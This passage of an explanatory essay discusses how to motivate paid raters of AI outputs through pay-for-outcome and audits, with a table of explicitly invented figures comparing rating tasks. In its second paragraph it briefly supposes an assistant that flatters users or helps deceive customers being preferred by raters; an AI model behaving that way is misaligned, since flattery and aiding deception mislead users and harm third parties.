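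The same idea could work for some paid raters. A programmer could choose between two pieces of AI-written code and then have to finish the program with the one they chose. If the company paid for the finished program and not by the hour, choosing bad code would mean more work for the same pay within hours.

This approach works only for faults that people notice and mind. A user could be happy for years with an assistant that flatters them or gets the history of a foreign war wrong. And someone who wants help deceiving customers will choose the assistant that gives it. Higher stakes would make these choices reflect more accurately what users want, but wouldn't make them more reliable evidence of what is true or harmless.

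### Which rating tasks suit audits?

The audit condition gives very different results for different tasks. This table uses invented numbers for a company that checks 5% of ratings.

| Task | Cost of care | Chance of passing, quick look | Chance of passing, with care | Stake needed per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the answer follow the user's instructions? | $0.33 | 60% | 98% | $18 |
| Is the drug dose right? (a nurse with a reference book) | $5 | 60% | 95% | $286 |
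| Is the proof correct? (a mathematician) | $100 | 55% | 95% | $5,000 |
| Is the proof correct? (a rater with no mathematical training) | $1.67 | 50% | 52% | $1,667 |
| Is the reply tactful? (one expert as auditor) | $1.67 | 50% | 55% | $667 |

Audits suit the first two tasks best because the company can establish the right answer, careful reading makes a large difference, and the threat of losing work can easily give raters a reason to be careful. For the drug dose task, the company can write new golden questions with little effort by changing a number in a correct answer.

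Audits could also motivate the mathematician, but only if the stake were very large or the checks frequent, and each check takes another mathematician an hour. The company would do better to pay the first mathematician for an hour of work and ask for written reasons. A large stake would mostly punish the rater with no mathematical training for unlucky guesses.

Tact is the least suitable for checks with consequences, even though the table shows a smaller stake for it than for the proof. The auditor's verdict on tact is one person's opinion, and the easiest way for raters to pass more often is to learn that person's taste. A company could use hidden repeats to find raters who click at random, and pay the others for their time whether or not they agree with the auditor. If two of the remaining raters still disagree about whether a reply to a grieving user is kind or cloying, the company should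 keep both ratings.
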